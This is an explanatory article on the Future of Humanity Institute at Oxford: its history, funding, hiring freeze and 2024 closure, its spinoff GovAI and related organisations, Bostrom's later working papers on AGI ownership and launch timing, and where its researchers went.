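# After the Future of Humanity Institute: its spinoffs, its successors and where its researchers went

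## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and how did it end?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded and directed it. It opened in 2005, and Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. Its staff came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science, economics and other disciplines, and studied humanity's long-term prospects. They did much to establish the academic study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. They also did early work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, and on AI governance, the study of the laws, institutions and norms that shape how people build and use AI.

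The main insider account is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who worked there from 2006 until it closed, describes the report as an oral history from some of the members and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough covered the same ground from outside in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), drawing on interviews with Bostrom, several former staff and a few other academics.

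### Founding, method and growth

In the early 2000s Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty, writing about existential risk and about using technology to enhance human beings. He learned from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that James Martin, an entrepreneur who had made a fortune in information technology, planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom put his case to the university's development office. According to staff lore, the university then seated him beside Martin at a donors' dinner, though Bostrom remembers no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for FHI for three years. Extensions followed, and by Sandberg's figures Martin's school at Oxford provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012.

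FHI's researchers looked for a neglected subject, tried to show that progress on it was possible, drew other people in, and moved on once the subject could survive without them. Sandberg compares this to raising seedlings in a greenhouse. In its first years, FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, with help from a European Union grant. It largely wound down that work after 2010, when its staff judged that other questions mattered more. FHI also worked with the reinsurance company Amlin to study whether insurers who all rely on the same imperfect models of catastrophe might fail together. They produced a scoring system for that risk in 2015 and later passed the research to another Oxford institute.

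Two other subjects, existential risk and AI, lasted. In 2008, FHI held a conference on existential risk, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published an edited volume, *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom began a general book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines more capable than people. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. In 2017, the political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived to set up a programme on AI governance. The reasoning was that a technical solution to AI safety would not ensure that anyone used it. Smaller teams worked on biological risks, population ethics and, near the end, the moral status of digital minds.

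Bostrom tried to shield his researchers from ordinary academic duties. They did not have to teach, and as FHI's funding became less restricted, they felt less pressure to publish in conventional journals. In return, they accepted contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that because it is close to impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, FHI could only take a chance on unproven people by offering short contracts. Perhaps 30% of those hired received an extension. He thinks the arrangement kept out people who mainly wanted a career, but it also made FHI depend on a steady flow of new appointments. In a more personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg (2024) concedes that the high turnover "really bit us once we could not hire".

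For several years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they took on some less relevant projects to pay the bills. *Superintelligence* brought in more money. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the Faculty's history. FHI used the new money to let staff form their own teams, and in 2018 it started a two-year programme for young researchers and a set of doctoral scholarships. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors, and its office had desks wherever they would fit.

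### From the freeze to the closure

FHI staff were already worried about trouble with the Faculty. In 2019 they wrote a shared document listing threats to FHI's existence and voted on the entries. One participant told Ough that many of them had listed some form of administrative obstruction, and that some had specifically listed a hiring freeze.

The freeze began in 2020, late in the year according to Ough. It stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions. The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute website attributes the freeze to the Faculty, while Ough attributes it to the university. FHI employed people on short contracts, so it shrank gradually as contracts ended and nobody replaced those who left, and the losses were hard to reverse. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge the university's vice-chancellor to grant it more autonomy, but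 staff recalled that the request was poorly received.

In August 2021 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies of FHI, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to invest in communication with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter later reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but set FHI back administratively by about a year. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had hoped the letter would help FHI improve, and that Bostrom had done a great job of building the institute.

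FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left in the same year and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The rest of the institute had moved to Trajan House, an office building it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and by then it had many people and funders in common with FHI. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles, left that month, and the Faculty lent a part-time administrator to cover a fraction of her hours. In the autumn the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent donor to effective altruism, collapsed in a fraud that damaged the reputations of people associated with the movement.

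On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent in 1996 to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technologies, after hearing that a critic, the philosopher Émile Torres, was likely to make it public. In the email, which was part of a discussion of offensive styles of communication, Bostrom, then 23, wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people. He added that he liked the bluntness of the sentence and thought it true, and he spelled out a racial slur when describing how most people would hear it. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom (2023) repudiated the message and said he had first apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrients and health care sometimes leads to differences in cognitive capacity, and that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes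 also contribute to differences between groups.

That last remark also drew criticism. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it insensitive. Torres and other critics took the two texts as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. The student newspaper Cherwell, in *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, reported that the university and the Faculty had begun an investigation and that a university spokesperson condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". The Faculty's board published a notice on 13 January rejecting the views and the language.

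Oxford suspended Bostrom during the investigation and forbade him to contact colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. One of the remaining staff told Ough that when they asked the university what would happen to the institute, it refused to discuss the matter with anyone but the director, Bostrom. On 10 August 2023 the university wrote to Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist or a holder of racist views and that it believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

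Throughout these years senior staff looked for a solution. They considered keeping Bostrom in charge of research and hiring a chief executive to handle management. They discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university to become a separate legal body. They also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. None of these changes happened. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, though Ough reports no evidence of this beyond their word.

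In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who came to tell him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom, who has since left Oxford, told Ough that the end came as a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let the institute "bleed out". Bostrom said in an earlier magazine article by Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), that he wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020.

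### Explanations of the closure

FHI's staff say the Faculty obstructed them. Sandberg writes of "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He adds that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers from outside philosophy, which was a serious handicap for an institute that wanted to combine several disciplines. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to stifle FHI's work. Several said that relations had worsened when a new chair took over the Faculty in 2018. The chair declined to comment to Ough, so public accounts of the Faculty's motives come mostly from people who were in conflict with it.

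Oxford has said very little. Its statement, printed in the Oxford Times and sent to Ough in reply to a detailed list of questions, says that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided to close FHI after such consideration. It also recognises the institute's important contribution and says that researchers elsewhere in Oxford are likely to continue the work. In a second version, given to the student newspaper Cherwell for *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, Oxford calls the decision difficult and thanks the research team. Neither version mentions the freeze, the email or any fault on FHI's part. The only more specific reason comes from Bostrom, who says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and, when he asked, that the email had played no part.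 Oxford has not contradicted him. A shortage of administrative capacity would fit some of the FHI staff's complaints, since Sandberg also mentions the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring, but it is unclear whether the Faculty could have found more.

Former insiders also fault the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI in the early 2010s before helping to start a sister centre at Cambridge, wrote in an online discussion that during his time "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough collected were small. Staff used Gmail when the university required Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card bought for a guest, so the Faculty kept paying for it. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI who also criticises the quality of its research, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better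 than the head of an institute in a political setting, and that his autocratic leadership had overridden warning signs.

Sandberg concedes part of this in his final report. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. He adds that it kept the informal structure of a small group for too long as it grew. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, says the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. That difference widened as FHI attracted money with fewer conditions. The Global Priorities Institute, however, had similar interests and outlasted FHI in the Faculty. It employed William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. Ough describes the institute as less eccentric than FHI and easier for other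 academics to understand.

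## Which organisations grew out of it?

In FHI's final report, Sandberg credits the institute with "great fitness in propagating successors", but adds that many of them have different goals or do not resemble FHI. Only GovAI is clearly a spinout, since its team left Oxford and continued as a separate legal body. The other organisations have looser ties to FHI. One had an FHI administrator as its first executive director, another grew from a research paper, and a third carried on a series of surveys.

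### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI's history starts in 2016 with the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale University. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was a founding member of the group. In 2017 Allan Dafoe set up the Governance of AI Program at FHI, and in 2018 he founded its successor, the Centre for the Governance of AI. He published his research agenda for the field the same year. Sandberg writes that the programme and the agenda gave the field "a name, a plan, and a home at FHI".

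The team's early work ranged widely. In 2018, Jeffrey Ding published a report on China's AI capabilities that challenged common beliefs about competition between China and the United States. Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a "windfall clause", a mechanism for spreading the benefits of advanced AI across humanity rather than only to private companies. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the failed attempts in the 1940s to put nuclear weapons under international control, and found that such radical schemes can win broad support, though that support can be tenuous and cynical.

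Sources give different founding dates for GovAI because they count from different events. GovAI's website gives 2018, when the centre itself was founded, and lists the groups of 2016 and 2017 as predecessors. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Garfinkel writes that GovAI began ten years ago, which includes its time at Yale. The date of independence also varies. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, gives June 2021. GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit that October but did not have its own legal entities until 2024.

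### Why GovAI left

GovAI announced in 2021 that it would become an independent nonprofit because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Oxford had told the team that he could not hold both positions, and GovAI could remain an Oxford research centre only if he did. The announcement also gave two longer-standing reasons. The team had already considered creating a nonprofit, partly for its "much lower administrative overhead", and most members of its network worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

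Sandberg gives a harsher explanation, writing that the team left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the Faculty's administration. He does not mention DeepMind, and GovAI's announcement does not mention the Faculty or the freeze.

The two accounts are largely compatible. A ban on dual appointments is an administrative restriction, although GovAI attributes it to the university rather than the Faculty. GovAI's annual report for 2021 supports Sandberg's account more strongly. It lists greater flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme development as a particularly significant result of leaving, and the freeze had stopped hiring and fundraising at FHI. The freeze would also have made it hard to stay and recruit a new director from outside. The DeepMind offer therefore probably explains why the team left when it did, while Oxford's restrictions help explain why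 leaving looked better than reorganising.

Each side also had reasons for its wording. In 2021 GovAI still needed Oxford's approval for several FHI researchers to take prominent roles in the new organisation, so it had little to gain from criticising the university in public. Sandberg wrote after the closure, when he had a long list of grievances and no such reason for tact.

### How the exit worked

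The move took several months. Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux, who led policy, strategy and operations, did much of the work. At first, GovAI arranged fiscal sponsorship with the Centre for Effective Altruism, an existing charity that held its money and gave it legal status, instead of setting up its own charity. It raised $3.8 million for the following years from Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several other donors.

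Garfinkel became acting director. The first announcement had described Dafoe as a future co-leader, but he instead became president, advising the organisation and working on research projects. A new advisory board consisted of Dafoe, Toby Ord of FHI, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

The separation from FHI was gradual. When GovAI relaunched, its office was in the same building as FHI, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and the head of its AI governance team. GovAI was also not yet independent. According to its governance policy from the years of sponsorship, it was under the authority of the trustees of Effective Ventures, the charity that by then sponsored it. GovAI had committed to follow the advisory board's recommendations, but they were not binding.

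### The dispute over DeepMind

Dafoe's new job drew an objection as soon as GovAI announced it. A commenter with the username ofer pointed out that AI regulation could affect Alphabet's share price, and that GovAI's research agenda included the question of when and how states should take control of AI companies. The commenter argued that having a DeepMind employee help lead GovAI would create a severe conflict of interest over anything GovAI did, or avoided doing, about regulating such companies. The commenter later withdrew a claim that Alphabet has a duty to maximise its share price, but maintained that the main argument did not depend on it.

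GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation and agreed that it had to manage such conflicts. It described most of its policy work so far as cautious and said that in this work it had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not settled its rules, but it expected to have a board without a majority from industry, government or academia, and expected people with a clear conflict to withdraw from the decision concerned. It gave the example of a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behaved.

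The written policy that followed was stricter. Staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict had to withdraw from the decision, and those with a strong conflict also could not give opinions that might bias it. Garfinkel had final authority. GovAI did not accept donations from for-profit organisations, but this rule described only its current practice. In the same discussion, ofer welcomed the openness about funding but wanted a permanent ban on company money, because the hope of a future grant can influence research.

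These measures dealt with part of the problem. Withdrawing from decisions works well for a specific choice, such as whether to publish a ranking, but less well against the danger ofer had raised, that researchers might never propose a project that would embarrass DeepMind. Dafoe's move from co-leader to president reduced his formal power, though GovAI did not say whether the criticism had prompted it. He continued to chair the advisory board, which GovAI planned to turn into its governing body.

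He left before he could hold that power for long. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), he and Cotra departed when the advisory board became a formal board of directors. He remains an affiliate of GovAI, as do three other people who work at Google DeepMind. GovAI also gives AI companies feedback on their safety policies, and some of its former fellows go on to work for them. The question of how close GovAI should be to the industry it studies therefore still applies, although the original objection was only to his two jobs.

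### GovAI in 2026

GovAI completed a second separation in 2024, when it left Effective Ventures. It now consists of an American charity and a British nonprofit company that the charity controls. Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former manager, joined the board around that time. By late November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh, McCauley and Toner as its board. Ord, who had served since 2021, was no longer listed.

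The organisation had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, counting people in one-year visiting posts. Its team page listed about 60 people in late November 2026, more than FHI had at its peak. Spending rose from $6.07 million in 2024 to $11.9 million in 2025. About 60% of the 2025 total paid for staff and fellows, and some of the increase was the one-off cost of fitting out a new office.

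GovAI moved from Oxford to an office in King's Cross, London, in April 2025 to be closer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits. In early 2026 it was setting up an office in Washington, and later that year it advertised for a chief of staff to build up its presence there. Its money still comes from donors, including Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. GovAI acknowledged in its report for 2024 that it relied on a relatively small number of donors and wanted more.

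Training is now a large part of GovAI's work. Its main programme is a three-month fellowship in which people new to AI governance do a supervised research project. Applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. The 2025 report gives two totals for that year's fellows, 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the training chapter. The higher total matches the 125% growth GovAI reports from 2024, when it had 36 fellows. On either count, fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place. GovAI says that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. That figure does not show how many would have found such work without the fellowship, since GovAI chose them from a very large number of applicants.

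GovAI has continued its fellowships. One group worked in the UK from January to April 2026, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). In November GovAI was taking applications for summer 2027 in London and Washington, including places for people who want to work in communications, operations or other non-research jobs. It also offers one-year visiting posts for researchers, similar to FHI's old programme for young researchers. A newer one-year post pays someone to start an organisation in AI governance or safety, with $150,000 in initial funding from GovAI's partners.

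GovAI's research has moved towards questions that governments and companies face now. One of its larger projects in 2025 was about bioterrorism. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score does not show how much the danger to the public has risen. Luca Righetti built a simple model to estimate that increase from test results, using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. He assumed that AI helped a lone attacker plan an attack, and that among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, it raised the share who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. Under those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five experienced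 forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar central estimates, but all of them were highly uncertain. The model is best used as a way of reasoning about such tests, because its estimate depends heavily on inputs that nobody can measure well.

Other projects that year were more economic. In a randomised trial, Sam Manning and colleagues outside GovAI found that AI tools raised productivity in legal work by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks they tested. Amelia Michael found that the total cost of a large data centre is similar in the United Arab Emirates and the United States, which suggests that American companies have reasons other than cost for building in the Gulf. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared technical systems for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as buying goods online. One would link each agent to a responsible person who could be held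 to account if the agent broke the law.

GovAI staff also help make policy. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models, and GovAI has lent researchers to the British government and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. This work is quite different from FHI's speculative style, but it involves many of the same people. Garfinkel and Anderljung both worked on AI governance at Oxford before GovAI left the university, and GovAI's chief of staff, Georg Arndt, was a project manager at FHI.

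### Organisations with looser ties

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge is the organisation most closely related to FHI, though it was not a spinout, since no FHI team moved to Cambridge to form it. It started in 2012, while FHI was still growing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, helped its founders set it up and became its founding executive director. Sandberg calls the two "sibling institutes" that shared a focus on existential risk but developed separately. They also collaborated. In 2019 Shahar Avin of CSER led a design session at FHI that produced Intelligence Rising, a game in which players explore how competition over advanced AI might unfold. CSER continued after FHI closed. Ó hÉigeartaigh now directs an AI programme at another Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which began in 2016 and also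 had links with FHI.

According to GovAI, the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation grew out of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper that Dafoe and others published in 2020, while GovAI was still part of FHI. The paper set out how researchers might build AI systems that can cooperate with people and with one another, and help people cooperate among themselves. Most of Dafoe's co-authors on a companion article in *Nature* worked outside FHI, so the idea was not the institute's alone. The foundation is a separate funder of work on the subject, not a team that left Oxford. It was still active in late 2026, with Lewis Hammond, one of FHI's last researchers, as its research director.

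Two other bodies belong to the Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder. In 2011 FHI and the school began a programme on the impacts of future technology. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, researchers there, produced the much-quoted estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Their work continued in a separate programme at the school, later renamed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Future of Work.

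The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is the closest Oxford has to a continuation of FHI's AI governance work. Its documented links to FHI are the school that houses it and the people who worked at both, above all Ord, who became a senior researcher at the initiative. Oxford did not transfer FHI's AI governance team there, because most of that team had already left with GovAI. The initiative was active in 2026, when it had a visiting fellow working on AI and the financial system. GovAI lists it among the organisations that have supplied projects for GovAI's fellows.

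AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has the weakest tie to FHI of the organisations covered here. The two share a line of survey research, which continued outside Oxford, but nothing in FHI's account suggests that AI Impacts began at FHI. FHI first surveyed experts on when they expected machines to match human abilities in 2011. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran a larger survey with Dafoe, Owain Evans of FHI and others, and published it in 2017. The experts in that survey expected human-level AI within a few decades and saw some chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Grace and AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, and each time the experts forecast earlier dates.

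## Where did Nick Bostrom and the other researchers go?

When Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, Nick Bostrom was in a chalet in the Alps, working on a book. According to Ough, he was relieved and went back to work. His Oxford professorship, held since 2008, ended the same year. He now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small nonprofit he founded.

### The Macrostrategy Research Initiative

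The Initiative takes its name from the question that ran through much of FHI's work. On his website, Bostrom writes that he wants to understand humanity's "macrostrategic situation", especially how present choices relate to long-term outcomes or ultimate values. He thinks people know very little about this, and compares them to ants that busily carry needles from place to place without knowing why, or whether it does any good. He worries that someone who has missed one crucial consideration may spend years on things that hardly matter, or make the world worse with good intentions.

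The company behind the Initiative was set up before FHI closed. Its entry in the British company register, Companies House's *Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited*, lists one director, Toby Newberry, who was appointed on 7 August 2023 and gives his occupation as chief of staff. He had worked at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. Three days after his appointment, Oxford wrote to Bostrom to clear him of holding racist views, and some months later the Faculty decided not to renew the last FHI contracts. Someone was therefore preparing another home for this research while Bostrom was still suspended, though the record does not show what part, if any, he played.

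In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Bostrom dates his post at the Initiative from 2024. The two dates are compatible if the company was founded first and he moved to it when FHI ended. He calls himself its founder and principal researcher, and elsewhere its director of research, but he was not a director in the legal sense. Newberry was still the company's only legal director in March 2026.

One known grant came from Jaan Tallinn, who had also helped pay for GovAI's launch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) records that advisers who help distribute his money recommended $154,000 for the Initiative. The Initiative had already been awarded an advance of $170,000, so the recommendation added nothing. The receiving charity was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that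 FHI helped start in 2006.

The advance was less than 3% of what GovAI spent in 2024. The Initiative may have other donors, but Bostrom's own pages list no budget for it, no other researchers and no programme apart from his own work. From the public evidence, it looks more like a legal and financial base for Bostrom than a new FHI.

### A plan for owning advanced AI

Bostrom has also changed how he publishes. *Deep Utopia*, his book about what people would live for if superintelligent AI had solved their practical problems, came out three weeks before FHI closed. Ough reports that it may be his last, because books take years and Bostrom thinks shorter projects suit a time when very capable AI is near. A page on one of his older websites, *Media resources and contact information*, mentions a forthcoming book on an undisclosed topic, but it does not list *Deep Utopia*, so the announcement may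 be out of date.

Since then he has written working papers, most of them about AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom considers who should own and control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. Some writers want the United States to build it in a national programme like the Manhattan Project. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former FHI intern, for this view. Others prefer an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Bostrom suggests leaving the work to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate these companies but promise not to nationalise them.

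In his most detailed example, a single American company issues three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares. The company could reserve the others for citizens of countries that had accepted rules on responsible AI, and give some of the 1,000-vote shares to its founders. Even a rival state could invest, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. The company would place some of its data centres abroad, so that no single government could easily seize everything.

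Bostrom gives three reasons for preferring this arrangement. Property law is old and well tested, and may hold up better under pressure than a new institution invented by governments. Powerful people who own shares have a personal interest in defending the arrangement, and foreign rivals who own some have less reason to start a dangerous race. The arrangement is also close enough to present practice that governments and companies might adopt it.

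He also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because Americans make up only 4.2% of the world's population. This is a fair but limited point against national projects. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. His estimate also leaves out the unequal votes in his own example, which could concentrate control far more than profits.

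Bostrom does not argue hard for the proposal. In a preamble for LessWrong readers, he calls it "basically the status quo" and says he wanted a worked-out version that people could compare with the alternatives. The 2025 paper, which compares particular institutions, continues a line of work from FHI. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn identified what would make superintelligence an unusual political problem, and derived a list of considerations that policy should give extra weight.

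### When to launch superintelligence

His next major paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), departs further from FHI's work. In it, he asks when humanity should launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today matter. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery could kill the patient immediately, but the disease will soon be fatal without it.

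His simplest model allows only two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

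(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as the risk, x, is below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch extended their remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to one in three.

At a 97% risk, expected remaining life rises from 40 years to 42, but only because the average includes a 3% chance of living for many centuries. Many people would refuse a bet that would almost certainly kill them immediately. Bostrom has told readers that the model is not meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. His more complicated models give less weight to each additional year for people who already expect a long life, and they allow for delaying the launch while safety research continues.

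About 170,000 people die every day, so a delay makes sense only while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe quickly enough to make up for those deaths. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, roughly 2.5% of them die each year. If the risk of catastrophe were 20%, another year would have to lower it by about two percentage points to justify the wait.

In most of the cases Bostrom tries, the best delay is either zero or a few years. The best delay is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. Fast progress soon lowers the risk, so a short wait is enough, while very slow progress gives little reason to wait. The exception is when a launch is extremely dangerous and research can hardly make it safer, in which case the best choice in the model is never to launch.

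The best launch date also depends on how people value the future. Those who care less about distant years should generally wait longer, because the extra centuries count for less. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, the best date is earlier. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

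At FHI, Bostrom was known for an argument for reducing existential risk that counted everyone who might ever live. On that view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of existential risk too, but left it for future work "which might never get done". He also warns that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors.

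Bostrom has lost at least one admirer's support over the paper. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, once wrote that *Superintelligence* might turn out to be the most important alarm bell since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about pesticides. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström now accuses Bostrom of arguing for accelerationism, the view that AI development should go faster, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's defence is that in many of his papers he works out the consequences of one set of assumptions and does not give his overall view. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and the note makes the limits clear. But he has published only the half of the analysis that favours speed, so readers looking for policy advice cannot weigh it against the other half.

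Bostrom still writes about more speculative subjects. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a 2024 working paper, he suggests there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", roughly the powerful beings that may exist beyond Earth, and that these norms matter greatly for how people develop AI. He left such ideas out of the timing paper because they are hard to handle, though he considers them relevant. He has also written with Carl Shulman about how people might live alongside AI systems that have moral status, a subject FHI began to study in its last years.

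Former colleagues still read Bostrom's drafts. Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg commented on both the ownership paper and the timing paper. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose resignation letter had criticised Bostrom's management, commented on the timing paper.

### Where the others went

Most people who worked at FHI would have left even if Oxford had never closed it, because their contracts were short. Sandberg's rough estimate of how many contracts FHI extended implies that about seven in ten new hires could expect to leave when their first contract ended. Someone hired in 2018 for two years would probably have left by the end of 2020, with or without the freeze. The freeze turned this ordinary turnover into a decline, and FHI also lost senior researchers who might otherwise have stayed.

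The table shows where twelve of the best-known researchers went. It gives a date for each later post because people in this field change jobs often, and some may have moved again. "By 2024" means the exact year of departure is uncertain.

| Researcher | Role at FHI | Left | Later post or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | AI alignment researcher | Before the freeze | Anthropic (November 2024) |
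| Allan Dafoe | Head of AI governance | 2021, during the freeze | Google DeepMind (2026) |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Head of the programme for young researchers | August 2021, during the freeze | Commented on Bostrom's timing paper (2026); post uncertain |
| Jan Kulveit | Researcher; led Covid-19 forecasting | 2023, during the freeze | Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, Prague (2025) |
| Jade Leung | AI governance researcher | By 2024 | UK AI Security Institute (2025) |
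| Owain Evans | AI alignment researcher | By 2024 | Truthful AI, a nonprofit (2025) |
| Robert Long | Head of the digital minds programme | By 2024 | Eleos AI, a nonprofit (2025) |
| Stuart Armstrong | AI safety researcher from 2011 | By 2024 | Co-founder of an AI safety start-up (November 2024) |
| Eric Drexler | Senior researcher | By 2024 | Research on AI governance and strategy (November 2024) |
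| Toby Ord | Senior researcher | At the closure | Oxford Martin School (November 2024) |
| Anders Sandberg | Senior researcher from 2006 | At the closure | Mimir Center (November 2024) |
| Lewis Hammond | AI researcher from 2019 | At the closure | Cooperative AI Foundation (late 2026) |

Leike and Dafoe went to AI companies, but not because FHI closed. After leaving FHI, Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ough writes that every major language model now relies on it. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Dafoe left for DeepMind when GovAI became independent.

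Leung took a senior technical post in the British government's institute for testing advanced AI. Several of FHI's junior researchers had earlier gone on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. In 2021 Leung and several colleagues helped write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's ability to withstand extreme risks.

Others started or led small organisations, often to continue their FHI work. Long's programme there had examined what AI sentience would mean for ethics and policy, and Eleos AI works on the same question. Evans and two of FHI's young researchers had helped create a widely used test of whether language models give truthful answers. Armstrong is chief mathematician at his company, which is trying to develop fundamentally safe AI. Kulveit's group was recommended for $64,000 in the 2024 funding round that also supported Bostrom's Initiative.

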